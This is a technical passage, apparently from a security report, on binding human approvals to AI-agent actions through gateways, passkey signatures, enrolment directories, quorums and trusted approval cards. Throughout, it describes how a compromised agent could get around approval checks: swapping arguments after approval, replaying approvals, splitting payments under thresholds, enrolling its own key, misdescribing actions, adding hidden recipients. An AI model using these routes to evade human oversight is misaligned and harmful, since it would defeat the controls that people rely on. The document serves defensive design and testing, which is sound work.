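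If the system crashes after marking the approval as used, the transfer may or may not have gone out. Paying before marking the approval as used is worse, because after a crash the approval could still look unused and the system could pay again. Under the draft, a valid set of approvals doesn't make it safe to retry an action whose outcome is uncertain. The operator has to find out whether transfer 8841 went out and, if it didn't, get a new approval before retrying.

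The executor should also run its own stored copy of the action, not one that the agent sends after the approval. One reason is that canonicalization discards differences such as a detour in a file path, so several raw calls can share a digest, and the approver has seen only the cleaned-up version. A stored copy also prevents the agent from changing the action after the approval. LangGraph and Agno failed the binding test in the audit because they execute whatever arguments the run's state contains when the run resumes, and Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies.

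### The ASU protocol, step by step

ASU combines these measures in a gateway on a separate machine. The agent has a session token for the gateway but none of the credentials for the bank or mail server. A call that needs approval goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway, possibly with an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway turns the call into a descriptor, which lists the tool, the kind of effect (such as paying, sending or deleting), the typed arguments, all recipients, the user, the session, the agent, and the issue and expiry times. It leaves the agent's explanation out.
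3. The gateway computes h = SHA-256(JCS(descriptor)) and applies its policy, which can allow the call, deny it or require approval.
4. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the request.
5. The user opens the gateway's approval page on a phone. The page displays the action from the stored descriptor and asks the user's passkey to sign a challenge c.
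6. The gateway verifies the signature with the user's enrolled public key and stores it as a receipt.
7. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway consumes the approval and executes the stored descriptor. If the agent sends arguments again and their digest differs from h, the gateway refuses and nothing runs.

The challenge in step 5 is:

- c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest}))

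The tag is a constant that marks the signature as an ASU approval, so a passkey signature made for another purpose can't serve as one. The approval identifier and the nonce tie the signature to one request. The grant digest is empty unless the user also allows similar actions in future.

This challenge contains less than Schrock's context. The expiry time is inside h, but there is no policy digest, so the signature doesn't show which version of the rules applied. There is also no audience, which is acceptable if the gateway that requested the approval also executes the action. If another system executes it, ASU has a mode where the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing h, an audience, an expiry time and a single-use identifier. A payment system that checks only this token relies on the gateway's key. It must also check the receipt to get evidence from the controller's phone.

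### Standing approvals and split payments

People who approve forty similar actions a day soon want to approve them all at once, so ASU's page offers an "allow similar" box. If the user ticks it, the gateway, not the agent, derives a *grant* from the approved action. The grant's digest becomes part of the signed challenge, so the user's signature also covers the limits of the permission.

Every argument in the grant keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly allows it to vary. An amount may vary up to a cap, and free text up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. The grant also has a maximum number of uses, a cap on the total and an expiry time, and it works for only one tool in one session. A user who approves a $40 payment to a supplier could allow further payments to that supplier up to a limit, but no payment to anyone else.

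Such a limit does little if the agent can stay below the threshold that triggers approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with ten payments of $50 to a known payee. Without a limit on the total, all ten went through because the policy allowed each one without approval. ASU's default policy adds up a user's actions across sessions and requires a new approval after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, and no grant can replace that approval. Under this rule, the agent never reached its $500 goal without approval. But the rule limits the rate of spending, not the total, so an agent that stays just under $200 in every ten minutes can still move almost $1,200 an hour to payees that the policy already accepts. A real deployment would also need a daily limit.

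The same weakness exists in payment mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy within set limits. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a mandate's budget limits the total of several payments only if the company integrating the protocol stores past payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it.

Adding up amounts also misses harm from a combination of different actions. A company may let an agent read its customer list and email suppliers, but forbid it to send them the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving single actions can't detect such cases. It proposes a ledger that tracks where data came from and shows the approver which forbidden workflow the pending action would complete. Used as a gate before execution, the paper's monitor sharply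 reduced how many unsafe effects went through.

Yu and colleagues offer two further options. Their grants set how many times the custodian, the component that holds the credentials, may execute the operation. The limit is one for a high-stakes transaction, while a grant for something like reading an inbox can be unlimited. A user can also approve an ordered list of operations with one signature over the hash of the whole list. For ten known invoices, a list is safer than a standing grant because it authorizes only those ten, though the user has to read them all.

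### What binding achieved in tests

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with an otherwise similar design in which the user's passkey approves a run or session rather than a specific action. They ran each scripted attack by a fully compromised agent 20 times against each design. A simulated approver looked at the main fields on the screen and missed changes with assumed probabilities.

Four of the attacks happen after the approver says yes: replacing the arguments, replaying a used approval, using a standing approval for a new recipient, and redirecting a symbolic link. All four succeeded every time against the session-wide approval and never against ASU. Like ASU, the session-wide design used a separate phone and a valid passkey signature, but its approvals failed because the signature didn't specify which action it was for. One-time codes have the same defect, and replacing the arguments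 and redirecting the link each succeeded against them every time.

The researchers call this result expected, and it largely follows from the design, since a gateway that compares digests will reject a different digest on every trial. The tests show that the code performs the comparison at the right moment. They can't rule out attacks that nobody scripted, and each scenario used only one technique. The Microsoft code and the Agent Payments Protocol also withstood the binding attacks that the researchers could run against them, so the protection doesn't depend on ASU's format.

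The zero for standing approvals also depends on how carefully the approver reads requests. The researchers repeated that scenario with a careless approver, who accepts 30% of requests without reading them. The attack then succeeded in 70% of trials against ASU, compared with 30% against a version without an "allow similar" box, because one careless approval of a grant also covers its later uses. These percentages reflect the researchers' assumptions about people, but the mechanism is plausible and is a reason to keep grants small.

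Binding takes almost no time. On a laptop, ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needs approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey signature. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 1.21 milliseconds for a complete call through their protocol and 0.45 milliseconds for a direct call. Both sets of measurements exclude network delays and the time the person needs to decide. In the wire example, the phone signs more than three and a half minutes after the request is issued.

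### Other designs that bind approvals

ASU's designers don't claim that its central idea is new, and several other designs also tie an approval to an action. The designs differ mainly in the evidence they leave.

| Design | What the approval covers | User's signature over it | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | Digest of the full action | Yes | Scripted attacks |
| SUDP | Digest of the operation and its limits | Yes | Speed only |
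| ADR 0030 | Digest of the full action | No | Withstood substitution in tests by Kodathala and colleagues |
| Consent Integrity | Digest of the exact action | No | Prototype, on two collections of commands |
| CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests | Details that the requesting program supplies | No | In commercial use for agents |

In the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), an operation o describes the action, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how often it applies. The custodian issues a fresh random value r, and the user's passkey signs β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)), where H is a hash function and ‖ means concatenation. To redeem the approval, the custodian uses up r, checks that the permission has not expired and that it is itself the party entitled to act, recomputes β from the operation it received, and verifies the signature. It uses up r even if a later check fails,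 so nobody can retry with the same value.

SUDP goes further than ASU by having the custodian store its credentials in encrypted form. The user's device sends a key for unlocking them with each approval, so someone who copies the custodian's storage can't use the credentials. An attacker who controls the custodian while it is running can still read them, and Yu and colleagues leave that problem to protected hardware. They support their security claims with written proofs and have not tested the protocol against attacks.

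ADR 0030 is a design document for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, accepted in June 2026. It requires the system to compute a digest over the full action, consume the approval at the moment of execution, and refuse the action whenever a check can't be completed. It also forbids counting a language model's output as a human approval. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, any substitution after approval caused a digest mismatch. However, the user doesn't sign the digest, so the design protects the company that runs it but gives the receiving bank nothing to check against the controller's key.

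*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines Consent Integrity for coding agents through four conditions. A trusted component must compute what the approver sees from the real action. What the approver sees must include the facts that matter for security, such as whether a command sends data out or deletes files. The agent must not be able to display content in the approval channel or answer through it. Finally, no other action may execute under the resulting consent. Weng's prototype ties each approval to a hash of the action, but Weng assumes that all of the agent's actions pass through the trusted component and that the approval channel is safe.

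For coding agents, the hard part is knowing what a command does. The digest of "Run deploy.py" stays the same even if the file changes, so Weng's prototype reads the script too. It asks for approval only if it finds a danger or can't analyze the command. It didn't ask before allowing 10% of 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary programs, and binding can't help there because there is no approval to bind. It also marked 87% of 28,798 examples of normal use as impossible to inspect, and each of these would interrupt the user. A longer list of trusted programs reduces the interruptions but lets more misuse through.

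Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is an older standard from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login protocols. A program requests permission from an authorization server, the server contacts the user's phone, and the program receives an access token after the user agrees. Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard from 2023, lets the program specify exactly what it is requesting permission to do, such as pay a certain amount to a certain account. When the two are combined, the user reviews a specific request on a device separate from the agent, using technology that many companies already have.

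The resulting token is a *bearer token*, which anyone who holds it can use. It doesn't contain the user's signature over the payment details, which come from the program that made the request. If the authorization server signs the token, the receiving bank can verify that the server granted a permission, but it has to rely on the server for whether the controller agreed. A company can combine the two approaches, because Schrock's draft allows an authorization server to check the controller's signed approval before granting a permission, provided that the server ties each approval to a single grant.

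These bindings don't protect an approver who was misled before signing. If the agent writes the text on the controller's screen, it can describe a routine supplier payment while the action object specifies a different account. The controller reads the description and signs. The digest matches, the nonce is fresh and the audience is correct, so the payment system sends $2.4 million to the wrong account with a valid approval on file.

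## Showing that a human approved, and which one

A signature over the right transfer must also come from the right person, and a valid signature shows only which key made it. "The controller approved this transfer" contains several further claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A particular key signed | A valid signature under an independently obtained public key | Where the key is and who used it |
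| The key is in particular hardware | Authenticator attestation from enrolment | Who holds the hardware |
| Someone touched the device | The user-presence flag | Who touched it |
| The device verified an enrolled user | The user-verification flag | Which person, if several can unlock it |
| That user is a named person | An identity check at enrolment and a directory entry | Whether the person has shared the device since |
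| A living person took part | A liveness check through a trusted sensor | What the person was agreeing to |
| The person intended this decision | A gesture for this one request, a signed digest and a truthful display | Understanding, pressure and good judgment |

A claim in the table doesn't imply the ones above it. A key can sign when nobody is in the room, and detecting a living face on camera doesn't show that a key has signed anything. In the opinion piece *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais objects to products that label every successful check "human-approved", and asks that they report which of these things they observed.

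The full statement is true only if every claim in it is true, so it can't be more probable than its least probable claim. If one enrolment in 200 puts a key under the wrong name, the record alone can't justify more than 99.5% confidence that the controller approved, however good the fingerprint reader is.

### What a passkey signs

Schrock's draft and ASU both let the approver sign with a passkey. Passkeys are based on the standard *Web Authentication* (2026), known as WebAuthn. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the third version on August 25, 2026. WebAuthn describes two exchanges. During registration, the authenticator creates a key pair for one service, and the service stores the public key with the user's account. During authentication, the service sends a challenge and the authenticator returns a signed answer called an *assertion*.

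The authenticator doesn't sign the context hash c on its own. Leaving out optional fields, the calculation is:

- client data = {type, challenge, origin}
- authenticator data = SHA-256(relying-party identifier) ‖ flags ‖ counter
- s = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

| Field | Who writes it | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The browser, copying it from the service | It equals c |
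| Origin | The browser | It is the address of the real approval page |
| Relying-party identifier | The authenticator, as a hash | It is the domain the key belongs to |
| User-presence flag | The authenticator | It is set, meaning that someone made a gesture |
| User-verification flag | The authenticator | It is set, meaning that a PIN, fingerprint or similar factor matched |
| Counter | The authenticator | It is higher than last time, if the authenticator keeps one |
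| Signature | The authenticator | It is valid under the enrolled public key |

The challenge ties the assertion to the transfer. Schrock requires the verifier to check that the challenge equals the context hash and that the user-verification flag is set. The origin protects against look-alike pages. If such a page relays a genuine challenge, an honest browser writes the page's address into the client data, and the verifier rejects the assertion. But the authenticator receives only a hash of the client data, so it can't check whether the origin is true. The relying-party identifier adds protection because each key belongs to one service's domain, and the browser and authenticator together enforce that limit.

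Both fields refer to the page where the controller signed, while the audience in Schrock's context refers to the system that will pay. A payment system needs all three values before it can recheck the assertion.

The authenticator's signature counter goes up with each signature, so a value no higher than the last one suggests that someone has copied the key. Authenticators may leave the counter at zero, as many do for passkeys that exist on several devices, and it then can't be used to detect copying.

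The user-presence flag records a gesture, typically a touch. The user-verification flag records that the authenticator verified the user, but, as Gervais points out, the flag doesn't show which factor it used. W3C requires that a service not count user verification as an authentication factor until the key has set that flag once, and recommends asking for another factor of equal strength before accepting the change. Otherwise, someone who found a security key without a PIN might set one and then pass as its verified user.

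The standard also uses "user" loosely. An authenticator normally has one user, but W3C treats people who share an authenticator as the same user, so the verified user is anyone the device will accept.

### What attestation adds to the flags

Each flag is a single bit that the authenticator sets in its own response. W3C allows authenticators made entirely of software, and these can set both bits with no person present. The signature still verifies because the software holds the key.

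*Authenticator attestation* deals with this problem at registration. The device signs each new public key it creates with a built-in attestation key. A certificate describes the device's manufacture and capabilities, so the company can accept only keys from models that require a touch and a PIN or fingerprint. In *self attestation*, the device has no separate attestation key and signs the new public key with the matching private key, which proves nothing about the device.

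Attestation happens at registration, so later assertions don't contain it. W3C lists the attestation data among the items a service may keep. Keeping it should be mandatory for approval records, because otherwise the receiving bank can't tell whether a security key or a program set the flags.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the login requirements of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends attestation for federal enterprise systems but advises public services not to reject authenticators that lack it, because the ones the public uses often don't support it. A company can issue attested security keys to the few people who release large payments, but an online shop can't demand one from every customer whose agent buys something.

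### Keys on a machine that the agent also uses

A *device-bound* key never leaves the authenticator that created it, while a *synced* key can exist on several devices, for instance through a cloud account. A *software-held* key is stored in a file or keychain on an ordinary computer. Temoshok and colleagues treat a key as non-exportable only if protected hardware generates, stores and uses it. They require non-exportable keys at the highest of their three assurance levels, so synced keys are not allowed at that level.

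| Key | What an agent in control of the laptop can do |
|---|---|
| Device-bound, in a separate security key | Request a signature, but not touch the key |
| Device-bound, in the laptop's own chip | Request a signature and enter a PIN it has observed, but not supply a fingerprint |
| Synced | The same if the passkey is also on the laptop, and perhaps obtain a copy through the cloud account |
| Software-held | Use the key directly, and often copy it |

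Schrock's draft classifies keys by how they are held. Class A keys are bound to a device and require user verification, and Class B keys are held in software. In Class C, the operator of the approval tool signs for the approver after some form of login. Class C records must be labeled as such, and the draft advises verifiers to treat them as the operator's assertions.

Syncing can undo the separation between phone and laptop. If the controller's two devices share a cloud account, a passkey created on the phone may also be on the laptop where the agent runs, so either machine could answer a request that the gateway sends to the phone. The authenticator data includes a *backup eligibility* flag, which the authenticator sets permanently when it creates the key. An approval system can therefore refuse every key that is eligible for backup, if attestation gives it reason to trust the flag.

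A key that nobody can copy can still be used to sign without the user's approval. NIST's guidelines address this under *authentication intent*, which means that the user must respond explicitly to each request. The guidelines (Temoshok and colleagues) require the authenticator itself to establish intent, so that malware on the computer can't easily use it without the user's knowledge. A button on a security key meets this requirement well because software can't press it.

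### Enrolling a key under someone's name

All later signatures depend on who registered the first key. In one of W3C's sample flows, the user may be logged in with only a password when the service accepts a new key. An agent with an open session in the controller's account might then register its own key, and that key's signatures would verify under the controller's name. An identity check that the agent can't complete would protect the link between key and person. In W3C's workplace example, the employer mails out a security key with the passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN separately.

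Temoshok and colleagues require anyone adding a key to an existing account to log in at the strength the new key will be used for, or at the highest strength the account allows if that is lower. A password is therefore enough to add a hardware key to an account that has only ever had a password, and the record then shows a hardware signature whose connection to the controller may rest on that password. The guidelines also require a notice to the account holder through a separate channel. The notice helps only if the agent can't read or delete it, which rules out a mailbox that the agent manages.

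Account recovery amounts to another enrolment. NIST accepts saved or freshly issued codes, help from a designated contact, or a repeat of the original identity check. If the controller keeps a recovery code in a folder that the agent can read, the agent may be able to replace the controller's key, however secure the phone is.

In Schrock's draft, an *approver directory* stores the results of enrolment. Each entry contains an identifier, a public key, the key's class, its period of validity and the approver's roles. An authority signs one hash that covers the whole directory, so a receipt can include a short proof that the controller's entry is in the directory. The receiving bank can check that proof offline.

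The operator of the approval tool must not control this directory alone. The operator can't forge the controller's signature, but it could enrol its own key under the controller's name, with the same effect. Schrock therefore requires the approvers' organization to sign the directory with its own key. If the operator runs the directory on the organization's behalf, an administrator or a group of enrolled approvers must countersign each new entry. Verifiers must treat a directory that only the operator has signed as the operator's assertion, even if every approval came from a security key.

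How much the directory proves also depends on who disputes the payment. If the company tells the receiving bank that nobody approved the transfer, its own signed directory counts against it. If the controller denies enrolling the key, the directory is only the employer's claim, and the outcome depends on evidence from the day of enrolment.

To replace a key, the directory adds a new entry and ends the old one. A signature counts if the key was valid at the issue time in the signed context, so an auditor can still verify a March approval after the controller leaves in June. But a receipt can't show whether the company has revoked the key since. The payment system therefore needs the current directory before paying, and if the directory is unavailable, the draft specifies the result "indeterminate". A thief with a phone whose key has been revoked could backdate a new context to March, but the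 payment system compares the dates with its own clock and would refuse.

### Separation of duties and quorums

Schrock's draft prohibits the initiator of an action from approving it. This rule is weaker for agents because the record lists the agent as the initiator, and the agent's identifier always differs from the controller's. If the controller tells the agent to make the payment and then approves it, the record still satisfies the rule, even though the same person requested and approved the payment. The policy therefore has to identify the person for whom the agent acts and exclude that person too. In a one-person business, nobody else can approve the action, so the approval proves only that the owner confirmed what the agent was about to do.

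A policy can also require m approvals from n eligible people, such as any two of the controller, the treasurer and the chief financial officer. The verifier must take the list of eligible people from the current policy, not from whoever presents the signatures, and count at most one signature per approver. The draft requires software to pass a test in which one person fills two places, but signatures can't show that two identifiers belong to the same person, so the directory must prevent anyone from having two.

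Combining signatures from separate requests can make it look as if a quorum approved when none did. Suppose the controller signs a request for a transfer and the treasurer refuses. The agent asks again a few minutes later, and the chief financial officer signs, but the controller, warned by the treasurer, does not. There are now two genuine, unexpired signatures for the same transfer, but no two people approved the same request. Each request has its own authorization instance, so the two signed contexts don't match, and Schrock requires the verifier to reject the pair even when the action, policy, audience and approvers are the same. Approvers also sign refusals, and a refusal is final for its request.

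Some illustrative arithmetic shows what a quorum contributes. Let p be the chance that an attacker obtains a false approval from any one person, independently of the others. If p is 1%, two required approvers reduce the risk to p², or 1 in 10,000. Accepting any two of three raises it to 3p² − 2p³, about 3 in 10,000. Now add a chance q that one common cause produces all the approvals, such as a misleading screen that every approver sees or an administrator's account that controls every phone:

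- P(false quorum) = q + (1 − q)(3p² − 2p³)

With q at 0.5%, the risk is about 0.53%, almost 18 times as high. Once two people are involved, using different devices and separately managed accounts may therefore reduce the risk more than adding a third signature.

### Automated approvers

Some approvals legitimately come from software. A rule may release every payment under $500, or a model may review another agent's code. Gervais warns of records that describe an action as human-approved when it actually went ahead under an earlier delegation, and asks for records that distinguish the two. A workable set of labels would also separate out models and operators:

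| Label | What must support it |
|---|---|
| A person confirmed this action | A signature over this action's digest, with user verification, from a key enrolled for that person |
| A person gave permission earlier | The signed policy or grant, and the rule that applied |
| An automated approver allowed it | A signature from the software's own key, with the program or model and its version |
| The operator reports an approval | The operator's signature |

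ADR 0030 follows the same distinction in banning a model's output from counting as a human approval. A verifier can enforce the ban through the directory by giving automated approvers their own role and counting only people's keys toward a human stage. An approving model can then add its signature without that signature counting as the controller's.

The rule doesn't detect a model that operates a person's key, so it needs a gesture that the agent can't perform. It also doesn't cover a controller who pastes every request into a chatbot and taps whatever the chatbot recommends. In that case, the label "a person confirmed this action" would be accurate, even though the person contributed very little.

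### What vendors offer

Several companies now sell approval flows for agents. Most public information about these products comes from the vendors, so their statements about security are unverified claims.

The Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) comes from iProov, which sells face verification. According to Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, HAPS binds a machine-readable action to a provider's assertion that a human was present and approved it. iProov calls the specification experimental and has published it under an open license with test data and a partial reference program. HAPS doesn't specify how a provider establishes that a human is present, so one HAPS record can be much stronger evidence than another. The verifier has to decide which providers and methods to accept.

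iProov's own implementation uses face *liveness detection*, which looks for signs that an image comes from a living person in front of the camera. According to Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation*, an authorization product from Cerbos reviews the agent's actions and calls iProov's service when an action needs proof of approval. Andrew Bud, iProov's chief executive, claims that this protects against impersonation by agents because "agents will never have faces". But an agent doesn't need a face if it can supply synthetic video of its owner.

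Protection against that is therefore essential, and there is some independent evidence of it. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that Ingenium Biometrics tested iProov's Dynamic Liveness against injection attacks, in which false images bypass the camera. The product passed at the "High" level of a European technical specification. The test covered face capture, not the approval of an action, and included only one of the service's two products. iProov's *Trust Services Practice Statement* (2026) describes Dynamic Liveness as a way to identify people, and Express Liveness as the way to authenticate a known person for a specific signing, which is closer to a routine approval.

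Another flow combines products from IBM, Auth0 (a login provider) and Yubico (a maker of security keys). An IBM agent proposes an action, and a policy engine decides whether a person must approve it. If so, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the approver a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the approver must also tap a YubiKey. IBM claims that the result is non-repudiation, with clear proof that a specific, verified human authorized the action.

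A tap alone doesn't support that claim, because it shows only that someone holding the key was present. A PIN or fingerprint would be needed to show that this person was the enrolled user. The key must also sign the digest of the transfer. If it signs only a login to the approval page, the person is again linked to the $500,000 only by an entry in a vendor's database. The flow does keep the final gesture on hardware that no agent can operate, which is an improvement over a click in a chat window.

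Buchner and Louie's *x401*, a draft from the identity company Proof, lets a website demand evidence about the person behind an agent. The site answers the agent's request with a list of acceptable credentials and a challenge made from the site's identifier and a random value. The agent turns this into a request to a *wallet*, software that holds signed credentials, and passes the wallet's response back to the site. The response has to identify the agent that asked, so a different agent can't easily reuse it.

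Proof says in Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* that the user of its product authorizes the action biometrically, and that a hardware-protected key signs evidence linking the user's verified identity to the approved terms. The company says it verifies each person once, with a biometric and a government ID, and that the person then holds a credential in a cloud wallet. If this works as described, the receiving bank gets evidence of identity from outside the payer's own company, which Schrock's directory can't provide by itself.

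Two features of the draft limit what a bank can infer. Buchner and Louie assume that the agent has access to a wallet, keys or other means of meeting the requirement. If the wallet responds without a new gesture from its owner, the agent can meet the requirement alone. The site may also issue a reusable token after one successful proof. Later actions under that token rely on the earlier permission, so their records shouldn't show a new confirmation.

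### Three hard cases

Gervais describes an agent that is about to send a confidential customer file to an outside adviser. The system matches a face to an employee's stored template and labels the transfer "human-approved". The match shows only that the image resembled the employee, not that it was live. Even a live image wouldn't show a decision, since a phone's front camera can capture its owner's face while they read the news. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require an explicit action, such as tapping a physical or software button, but this shows only that the person intended to authenticate. To show that they approved this transfer, the record needs a signature, triggered by that action, over a digest covering both the file and the recipient.

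A colleague might pick up the controller's unlocked phone and approve the wire. An authenticator that requires only a touch will sign the approval. One that verifies the user should stop the colleague, because Temoshok and colleagues require its PIN or fingerprint check to be separate from unlocking the phone. They let agencies relax this for managed devices with short timeouts, but high-value approvals shouldn't use that exception. The check also fails if the colleague knows the PIN or once added a fingerprint to the phone. The assertion would then be no different from the controller's own, and Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that very few technical controls can detect deliberate sharing. Comparing a live face with one captured at enrolment would catch an ordinary colleague in most cases.

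The last case is an agent that operates its owner's laptop, with the same screen, keyboard and files. It can use a key held in software. It can also click any on-screen button, so a software button doesn't establish the owner's intent here, even if it satisfies NIST's guidelines for a face scan. A fingerprint reader or a separate security key requires a physical act, but the agent can still choose when the request appears, and an owner who is logging in to something else may touch the sensor without thinking. A phone with its own display is safer if its passkey isn't also on the laptop. A face check adds less here than it does against the colleague, because the owner's real face is in front of the camera most of the day.

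### Identification, privacy and exclusion

Checking a face at every approval would make the colleague's approval harder, but it has drawbacks for everyone else. Unlike a PIN, a face can't be changed after a leak. Temoshok and colleagues stress that biometric characteristics aren't secrets, since anyone can photograph a face, and they accept biometrics only together with a physical authenticator. They also recommend making the comparison on the user's device, because a central store of templates exposes many people at once. Passkeys already work this way, and the service receives only confirmation that the check succeeded.

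The guidelines require that at most one in 10,000 impostors matches by chance, in every demographic group. They also recommend that fewer than 5% of genuine attempts fail. At 5%, someone who approves forty actions a day would fail about twice a day. The guidelines don't set the 5% limit for each group, so a system could meet it on average and still reject people in some groups far more often.

For these reasons, NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. Gervais argues that this alternative needs controls suited to the same action, because an easy fallback would cancel the protection of the main route. A device-bound key with a PIN is a strong alternative, and for the $2.4 million transfer it is probably the better default for everyone, combined with a careful identity check at enrolment and a second approver. A live face check is most useful at enrolment, when a stranger could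 otherwise enrol as the controller, and when replacing a lost key.

Approval records can expose the people who give the approvals. A receipt the company sends to the receiving bank names the person who can release millions of dollars, and a collection of receipts shows when that person works and which suppliers they pay. Gervais recommends keeping a reference to the action and the outcome of the check, but not raw biometric samples. The bank can verify the controller's signature with an identifier and a public key, and the company can keep the matching name and identity documents private unless a dispute requires them.

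## Showing that the approver saw what was signed

The controller can use their own phone and fingerprint and still sign a transfer they would have refused, if the screen described a different one. In the 1990s, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, who worked on legally binding digital signatures for European projects, called the rule against this *what you see is what you sign*. The signer's screen must convey the same meaning as the signed data and omit nothing the data contains.

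An ordinary authenticator can't enforce this rule because, as Kodathala and colleagues note, it signs the challenge without displaying it. The phone asks for a fingerprint, and the controller knows about the transfer only from the web page that made the request.

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, express the problem in symbols. An action a has true parameters θ(a), such as its recipient and amount. The approver sees a description σ and agrees if σ fits what they wanted. In current confirmation dialogs, σ comes from the label on a button and from text that the model wrote:

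- σ = f(label, model text)

An attacker who influences either input needs only a harmless σ for a harmful θ(a). The remedy is to compute the description from the action itself and from the user's own instruction I:

- σ = g(θ(a), I)

Trusted code has to compute g, and the result has to reach the approver through a channel that the attacker can't alter.

### The Bybit theft

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on February 21, 2025 was a failure of this rule, though it involved human signers and no AI agent. Thieves took roughly $1.5 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to that time. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to sign before it released funds. According to S&P Global's *Bybit Hack Underlines Importance of Cyber Resilience*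 (2025), senior staff approved all the transfers to the attackers.

An interim report by the forensic firm Sygnia, summarized in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), points to a compromised computer at Safe, the maker of the wallet software. The attackers used it to alter the web application through which Bybit's staff signed. DL News reported that Sygnia had so far found no intrusion into Bybit's own systems. The signers believed they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

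Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*) infer that Safe's page showed the signers the intended transfer. They couldn't determine what appeared on the signers' hardware wallets, the small devices that held the keys. Some hardware wallets can't interpret Safe's format and ask the owner to approve without seeing the contents, which is called *blind signing*. Others would have listed the real fields, but the decisive part was encoded data that few people can read. One readable field did differ from an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same unusual value about five weeks earlier, so even a careful signer might have accepted it.

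Only trusted rendering failed. The signatures came from the enrolled keys, they covered exactly the request that executed, and enough people signed. Requiring several signers added little protection because they all relied on the same altered page. In the formula for false quorums, q represents this kind of common cause.

Rivas and colleagues suggest several checks that might have prevented the theft. If the wallet had allowed only the few kinds of transfer that Bybit needed, the signing device could have described each one in plain words on its own screen. An internal service could also have checked every signed request against company policy before it took effect. Similarly, an agent gateway that accepts only actions with typed, known arguments can describe everything it lets through, whereas Safe's general-purpose wallet allowed operations that no signer's device could display in plain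 words.

### The payment precedent

In European payment law, Article 5 of EU Regulation 2018/389 already ties a remote payment's authentication code to the amount and the payee, which is called *dynamic linking*. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it requires the payer to see both during authentication. The article also requires payment providers to protect the information they display to the payer.

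Secure Payment Confirmation, a W3C specification, applies the same idea to passkeys. When a website requests confirmation of a payment, the browser opens its own dialog showing the payee, the amount and the card or account. If the user agrees, the browser adds these details to the client data that the authenticator signs. The bank can then verify that the signature covers them. A malicious shop can't alter the dialog, because the browser produces it. The authenticator still receives only a hash, though, so the bank has to trust the browser. An agent that controls the browser program could show one payment and have another signed.

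Payee and amount describe a payment well, but they leave out too much about most other agent actions. Kodathala and colleagues measured the effect of showing only these two fields, using a gateway that still bound every argument. With the simulated approver from the binding tests and an agent that described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks succeeded with the short display and 6% with the full one. The short display left out an injected email's subject, text or additional recipient.

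### Rules for a trusted card

An *approval card* is the screen on which the approver decides. ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, computes every element of its card from the stored action, except for one region that contains the agent's explanation and is labeled untrusted. Different actions must also produce different cards. If Δ and Δ′ are two action descriptors, then:

- Δ ≠ Δ′ implies card(Δ) ≠ card(Δ′)

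Without this condition, an approver could read a card perfectly and still not know which of two actions they were approving. ASU's rules deal with specific ways in which a display can mislead:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Show each value with its type, and put text in quotation marks | Two values that a tool treats differently look the same |
| List every recipient, account, web address and file path in the title | The approver checks the main recipient and misses another |
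| Mark invisible characters, and replace long blank stretches with a count | Part of a value sits off the screen |
| Shorten long values, with a warning and a button to expand them | The important part gets lost in the middle |
| Keep argument names chosen by the agent in a separate section, each with a fixed prefix | A name imitates one of the gateway's own labels |
| Flag commands that contain program code | A short command conceals a longer program |
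| Collapse the agent's explanation and label it untrusted | The approver judges the description instead of the action |

In one test case, a user asks the agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent sends the email but adds a blind copy to an address of its own and leaves the copy out of its description. A card written by the agent shows nothing wrong. The trusted card names both addresses in its title and includes a line giving the number of addresses.

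Schrock's draft requires the signing program to produce readable text from the exact action object, not from a separate description. This is difficult for the $2.4 million transfer because the example object contains only a hash of the beneficiary's account number, which the controller can't compare with an invoice. The phone therefore needs the real account number and the salt. It should recompute the hash before showing the number, since otherwise the number on the screen would be another separate description.

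Payee names can also mislead the approver. In the sample card for Google's Agent Payments Protocol, Kodathala and colleagues found that the merchant chooses the payee's name, while the signature binds the payee's identifier. Two different payees can look identical, so the card should show the identifier next to the name. The Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has a form for asking users questions that forwards the server's text unchanged. In a test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts led to identical requests. The protocol's specification already tells developers to use another mode for sensitive questions. OpenClaw's card does better because it marks invisible characters and limits the length of what it shows. The other runtimes in the audit that pass structured arguments leave the display to the developer.

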